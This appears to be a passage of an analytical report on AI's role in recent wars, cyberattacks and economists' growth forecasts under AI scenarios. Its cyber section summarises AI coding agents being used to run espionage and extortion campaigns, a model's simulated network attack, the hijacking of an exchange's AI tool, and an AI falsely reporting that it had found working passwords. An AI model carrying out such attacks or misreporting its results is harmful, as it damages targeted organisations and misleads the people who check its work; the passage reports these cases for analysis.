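In Gaza, the Israeli military reportedly used a program called Lavender to identify suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. Feldstein writes that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks of the war, that officers sometimes had only 20 seconds to approve a target, and that about 10 percent of the identifications were wrong. That would be about 3,700 people, though it is unclear how many of them the military attacked. The figures come from unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine in 2024, and the Israeli military denied using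 an AI system to identify terrorists.

The best-documented system is the American military's Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, it drew on 179 data sources at one American command in 2024. It marks possible targets on a map, compares the weapons available to attack them, and lets an officer order the strike. Anthropic's language model Claude helps people search the data and look for patterns. Drew Cukor, who first led the project, says staff used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it.

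In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team that had more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but they did not face a real enemy who could hide, deceive them and shoot back. The Pentagon's goal in 2024 was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. Feldstein describes this as one decision every 72 seconds, which is correct for each of 20 people working in parallel and leaves each of them little time to notice a mistake.

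The war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026, was the largest test of AI in war so far. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, including 2,000 command posts and similar sites, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets.

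AI had made it possible to choose targets faster than the military could strike them. By one account, computer vision raised the number of targets the American military could choose in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and language models raised it to 5,000. At that rate, the list of 13,000 targets would have lasted less than three days, but the actual average was about 340 a day. By the ceasefire, planners had largely run out of high-value targets, and the military had fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk missiles and about half its stock of long-range stealth cruise missiles. A more intelligent system might have found better targets, but choosing them faster would have made little difference.

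The bombing killed most of Iran's senior leaders, badly damaged its navy and caused about $270 billion in economic damage, but it did not disarm the country. Feldstein cites intelligence reports that Iran later regained the use of most of its missile sites and launchers, including 30 of 33 sites along the Strait of Hormuz. Iran closed the strait and damaged or destroyed at least 228 American military structures or pieces of equipment, often with cheap weapons. Its Shahed drones cost $20,000 to $50,000 each, while an American Patriot interceptor costs about $3.7 million, and defenders usually fire two.

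### Errors in targeting

Pentagon figures from 2024 or earlier, reported by Air Force Times, give reason to doubt CSIS's claim that Maven can speed up decisions without a loss of rigour or judgement. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. Newer versions are presumably better.

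On the first day of the war, an American cruise missile hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base and had once been inside its walls, but American intelligence had not recorded the change. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note and the computer systems involved did not exchange data. An official quoted by Egypt Independent also said the failures went back years. American officials blamed people, and it is still unclear whether AI played any part in choosing the target.

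In this case, a more general AI could have helped by being more careful rather than faster. The school had its own website and was active on social media, so an analyst with an hour could probably have found it. A thousand copies of a moderate AGI, working at the same time, could spend an hour checking each of 1,000 targets and be done within the hour. But commanders would have to want the extra check, and the copies would need access to all the separate systems.

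Even basic facts about AI's role in the Iran war are uncertain. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to U.S. campaign in Iran* attributes the report that Maven found and ranked the first 1,000 targets to three people familiar with the system. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) says little is clear about how the military used AI. Feldstein says Maven has included Claude since 2023, while Klare says since late 2024. News reports also link Claude to the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in early 2026, but CSIS does not say what Claude did in that operation.

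### AI in cyber attack and defence

A moderate AGI would face fewer physical limits in a computer network than on a battlefield. Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent against about 30 organisations. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in at only four to six points in each operation. The hackers succeeded in a small number of cases. The AI sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work, so people had to check its results. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little evidence for others to verify the account.

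Three months earlier, Anthropic had reported that a single criminal used the same agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. One person could therefore use models well below moderate AGI to do work that used to take a team.

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested whether Claude Mythos Preview could carry out a simulated attack on a company's network without help. The attack had 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average. No earlier model had finished it. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected one. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

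AI's contribution to a cyberattack can be hard to judge, as the largest recent theft shows. In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). After its own investigation, Binance described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of the company's AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the hijacked tool was the only new element and that none of the other steps needed AI. If Segal is right, the theft is evidence that AI gives defenders more to protect, but it provides little evidence of how much AI helps attackers.

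AI has also helped defenders. Anthropic reports in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Such proofs used to take experts years. The proofs for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Because a computer can check each proof, many copies of an AI model can replace rare experts in this work.

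A proof covers only the property being proved. One of the new proofs shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. That proof would not stop an employee from trusting a fake recruiter, as in the preparations for the Binance theft. A moderate AGI could help defenders with more kinds of work, such as checking who has access to what, but it could also help attackers deceive people. None of these cases shows which side would gain more.

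### Whether AI has decided a campaign

Narrow AI has clearly changed tactics, but there is no convincing public evidence that AI, as distinct from cheap drones, has changed who won a major campaign.

The public record is a poor guide to the size of AI's effect so far. Governments hide their most successful cyber operations as well as their worst mistakes, and some victims never notice an intrusion. Much of the published evidence comes from ministries of countries at war, or from companies with products to sell, such as Palantir and drone makers. The record therefore probably exaggerates the benefits of AI on drones and may leave out its larger successes in intelligence.

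Hit counts also leave out the effects of what the enemy does to avoid being hit. Russian forces used to keep supplies about 60 to 80 kilometres behind the front. They moved them back to 100 kilometres or more after Ukraine began attacking the supplies with medium-range drones, some of which can engage targets partly on their own. The longer supply journeys weaken Russian units even when the drones hit nothing.

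The war in Ukraine is hard to use as evidence of AI's military effect, mainly because both sides have similar technology. If automatic guidance made every drone on both sides five times as effective, the same side would still win under Lanchester's laws, only sooner. A stalemate therefore does not show that AI is unimportant, since either side might lose quickly if it alone lacked AI.

The war with Iran is closer to a one-sided test, because the United States had far better AI for targeting. The result counts against the idea that choosing targets faster is enough to win. It is much weaker evidence about a moderate AGI, which could also have questioned the plan, looked for hidden launchers or helped to design cheaper interceptors. Such work might have changed the result if it had begun years before the war, but a few weeks of fighting would have left little time to build anything new.

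## Expert forecasts under different assumptions about ability

A forecast of AI's effect on growth usually combines a guess about how able AI will become with a guess about what AI of that ability would do to the economy. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) separated the two by asking the same people to forecast the American economy under three levels of AI ability.

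The survey ran from October 2025 to the end of February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters (people with very accurate records in forecasting contests) and 401 members of the public. Respondents took eight hours on average, and experts received $100 an hour, so they probably thought harder than people do in most surveys. But only about 3 percent of the invited experts finished, and only two of the economists came from the group reserved for famous ones, such as Nobel laureates. Karger and colleagues weighted the economists' answers by experience and continent to better represent all the economists they had invited.

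### Three levels of AI in 2030

Each scenario describes what AI can do at the end of 2030, whether or not anyone uses it. A capability counts only if the AI is about as reliable as a professional and costs no more than the professional's pay.

In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant. It writes literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student and can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take a person a day.

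In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take up to five days, replace nearly all of a company's customer service staff, and run a project lasting several days. It helps laboratories advance rapidly, but the results are improvements rather than revolutions. Robots can load a dishwasher in any American home, and driverless taxis can go wherever a human driver can.

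In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work. It shortens years of research to months or days, writes novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, and manages companies as well as a highly competent chief executive. Robots can clean any home in the world and fix its plumbing.

A moderate AGI would fall between the moderate and rapid scenarios. It is closest in ability to the AI in the moderate scenario, which does good professional work without surpassing the best people. But it is closer in breadth to the AI in the rapid scenario, since it could hold almost any desk job for months. Both scenarios also include robots, which a moderate AGI might not have. The rapid forecasts are therefore a rough upper limit on what the same respondents would expect from a moderate AGI.

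### What the respondents expect

The table gives the economists' median forecasts, in percent. Growth is the yearly average over five years. Participation is the share of people aged 16 or over who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6 percent in early 2025. The last two columns give the share of national wealth owned by the richest tenth of households, which was 71.2 percent in 2023.

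| Scenario | Growth, 2025–2029 | Growth, 2045–2049 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 | Wealth share, 2030 | Wealth share, 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 2.0 | 2.0 | 61.5 | 59.2 | 72.0 | 73.1 |
| Moderate | 2.6 | 2.8 | 60.7 | 57.0 | 73.5 | 75.0 |
| Rapid | 3.3 | 3.5 | 59.3 | 55.0 | 75.0 | 80.0 |
| No scenario assumed | 2.5 | 2.5 | 61.0 | 58.3 | 73.2 | 75.0 |

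Even in the rapid scenario, the economists' median forecast of 3.5 percent is below the 4 percent needed for a large economic effect as defined here, though a quarter of them gave a best guess of 4.5 percent or more. Their 80 percent interval runs from 1 to 7 percent, which easily includes a large effect but is far below explosive growth.

In the rapid scenario, the economists expect total output to grow more slowly than output per hour worked because fewer people would work. They expect output per hour to grow by 4 percent a year in the late 2040s, twice as fast as in the slow scenario. Karger and colleagues calculate that the gap in labor force participation between the two scenarios is about 11 million people.

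The other groups expect more growth from very able AI.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | 80 percent interval, rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 1.0 to 7.0 |
| AI experts | 2.6 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 2.3 to 9.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.2 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 1.0 to 7.0 |
| Public | 2.2 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 to 7.1 |

These are again median forecasts of yearly growth from 2045 to 2049. The AI experts' median reaches the threshold for a large effect in the moderate scenario. For both the economists and the AI experts, slightly more than half of the difference in growth between the slow and rapid scenarios appears by the moderate scenario, so neither group seems to think that the big gains begin only once AI surpasses the best people. The superforecasters lean toward that view, with only about a fifth of the difference appearing by the moderate scenario.

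### Whether people disagree about AI or about economics

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), Cunningham collected published growth forecasts and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". On this view, forecasters would mostly agree on growth if they first agreed on how fast AI would improve.

The highest and lowest published forecasts assume different levels of AI ability. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Daron Acemoglu's very low estimate, which assumes a modest tool, with Anton Korinek's scenarios for AGI, in which growth reaches 18 percent a year. It traces the gap to three questions, starting with which jobs AI can do at all.

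Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about their own respondents. Each economist had given low, middle and high growth forecasts, both overall and for the rapid scenario, and a probability for each scenario. The researchers fitted a bell curve to each set of forecasts. They used these curves and the probabilities to infer what each economist expected if progress was not rapid, combining the slow and moderate scenarios. They then pooled all the curves and split the total variance, a measure of how widely the forecasts spread, into four parts.

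| Source of the spread in economists' growth forecasts | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7 percent | 75.3 percent |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1 percent | 19.4 percent |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9 percent | 5.0 percent |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3 percent | 0.3 percent |

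Only the second and fourth rows measure disagreement, and the value in the second is more than fifty times the value in the fourth. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how soon it will arrive.

About two thirds of the economists' disagreement within scenarios is about growth under slow or moderate AI progress, partly because they gave the rapid scenario an average probability of only 14 percent. Much of that two thirds may have little to do with AI, because economists who agree completely about AI can still expect different growth if they disagree about immigration, tariffs or the next recession.

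Merging the slow and moderate scenarios also counts some disagreement about AI progress as disagreement about economics. A quarter of the economists gave slow progress a probability below 17 percent, and another quarter gave it 60 percent or more. Their growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by 0.6 percentage points in the first period, so the difference in probabilities alone could make two economists' growth expectations differ by about 0.3 points. By a rough calculation, it could explain about a fifth of the disagreement within the merged scenario, which is too little to reverse the result.

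The result also depends on who took part. If nobody expects rapid progress to add much growth, their views on how likely it is have little effect on their growth forecasts. Karger and colleagues illustrate their method with two imaginary forecasters who expect growth of 6 and 8 percent with rapid progress and about 2 percent without it. In that example, the difference between scenarios accounts for 89 percent of the variance. A survey with more people who expect growth of 20 or 30 percent from AGI would have produced a result closer to the example.

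So Cunningham could be right about the published extremes, and Karger and colleagues about a typical group of economists. A second survey supports Karger and colleagues. In February 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which polls a different group of experts every month, asked some of the same questions. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20 percent probability, compared with 10 percent in the main survey, but the growth forecasts for that scenario were similar, at 3.0 percent for 2025–2029 and 4.0 percent for 2045–2049.

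### Whether respondents took the rapid scenario literally

Cunningham finds these forecasts hard to believe. The rapid scenario is close to his definition of AGI, and AI would have another 20 years to improve after 2030, but the economists expect growth to be only 1.5 percentage points higher than under slow progress.

Some people defended the forecasts to him by saying that AGI could either raise or lower output. He replies that the forecasts should then cover a wider range, with worse outcomes at the low end. But the economists' low forecast for the late 2040s is 1.0 percent in the rapid scenario, higher than the 0.4 percent they give when they assume no scenario. His reply is a good one for the typical economist's forecasts. A few respondents did enter a fall of 100 percent as their low forecast because they thought AI might destroy civilisation, but such answers don't show up in a median.

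The 1.5-point gap is weaker evidence than Cunningham suggests, because AI would also keep improving after 2030 in the slow scenario. One economist expected AI to reach the rapid level by 2050 in all three scenarios. For that person, the gap measures the effect of getting very able AI sooner rather than later. Cunningham's objection applies better to the 3.5 percent forecast, which is low for an economy that has had something like AGI for 15 years.

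The timing of the questions could explain part of this. The first growth period ends at the beginning of 2030, almost a year before the date the scenarios describe, and the second begins in 2045, so neither would include a boom in the years between. One economist noted that growth in the late 2040s would be much lower if firms had finished adopting AI by 2045. The forecasts therefore don't rule out very fast growth throughout the 2030s, although few of the written explanations Karger and colleagues published describe it.

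The scenarios set a minimum ability and a maximum price, but they also leave out how many copies could run at once. That number largely determines growth in the models that treat AI as additional workers. An economist who imagined a few million expensive systems, rather than Cunningham's 100 million, could accept his reasoning and still forecast 3.5 percent growth.

Most economists gave other reasons, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey. They pointed to the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity, and to sectors where people would remain the bottleneck. They expected power plants, chips and data centres to take years to build, and an ageing population, lower immigration and trade wars to cancel some of the gains. Several doubted that a developed country could sustain double-digit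 growth, since none ever has.

Slow adoption is a strong reason to expect little growth before 2030, but a weak reason to expect little in the late 2040s, when firms would have had at least 15 years to adopt the AI described in the rapid scenario. Ageing and immigration don't explain the small effect, because they would slow growth in every scenario.

Other answers suggest that many economists pictured weaker AI than the scenario described. In the rapid scenario, they expect that in 2050 people will use generative AI during 62 percent of working hours, unemployment will be 6 percent, and about 20 percent of the workforce will have business and analytical jobs, the same share as today. These forecasts are surprising for a world in which AI has long outperformed every freelance programmer and bookkeeper, though they could prove correct if laws protect jobs or customers insist on dealing with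 people.

Karger and colleagues read the respondents' explanations and found that those who departed from the scenario mostly assumed faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. Those assumptions are closer to a moderate AGI than the scenario is. With weak robots, physical tasks would limit output, and growth of 3 to 5 percent would be easier to defend. Karger and colleagues also suggest that the survey's charts of past growth may have drawn respondents towards historical rates.

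The survey is therefore good evidence that most economists expect capable AI to spread slowly. But its questions did not cover a scenario with 100 million copies of a moderate AGI, so it is poor evidence about what those copies would do.

### Markers that AI had met by December 2026

AI had passed some of the scenarios' markers four years before the date they describe. In METR's tests, recent models succeed in half of their attempts at tasks that take a person about a working week. If those tasks resemble freelance programming, AI has passed the slow scenario's marker of completing half of all one-day software jobs. It has probably not met the moderate scenario's marker of completing almost all jobs of up to five days, because it succeeds only half the time on tasks of about that length.

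In mathematics, AI is well past the slow scenario, in which it rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. It has settled famous open questions such as the Jacobian conjecture, while the moderate scenario expects only improvements from research.

In broader office work, AI still falls short of the moderate scenario. That scenario requires an AI that can reliably run a project for several days, but the best model in the ORGWorld test completed only about 70 percent of simulated nine-hour workdays. In another test, the best AI matched a professional on about 16 percent of varied freelance projects. Neither test covers the household robots and driverless taxis that the moderate scenario also requires.

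The economists' average probability of 39 percent for slow progress now looks too high for mental work, though slow robotics could still make that scenario the best overall match in 2030. Lowering it would barely change their growth forecast. Weighted by the probabilities they gave, their scenario forecasts for the late 2040s average about 2.6 percent. If slow progress had no chance and rapid progress had a 20 percent chance, the average would be about 2.9 percent. News of better AI would therefore not change these economists' forecasts much unless it also changed their views on how AI affects the economy.

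### Military effects

Karger and colleagues did not ask about war, so their survey doesn't directly estimate whether moderate AGI would have a large military effect. Its growth forecasts do bear on whether a country could use AI to outproduce its rivals. If two countries started with equal economies, and one grew at the economists' rapid rate while the other grew at their slow rate, the first economy would be twice as large after about 47 years, or about 27 years at the AI experts' rates. In either case, the slower country would have plenty of time to copy the technology or build more weapons.

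The growth forecasts are a poor guide to how AI could increase military power by means other than economic growth. A million AI programmers could attack a rival's networks without any change in national output, and a general staff could start using AI for planning long before most hospitals adopted AI. A survey about these effects would need to specify the ability of one side's AI, the number of copies and the length of its lead, then ask military analysts how likely that side is to win a particular campaign. It should also ask what happens if both sides have the same AI.
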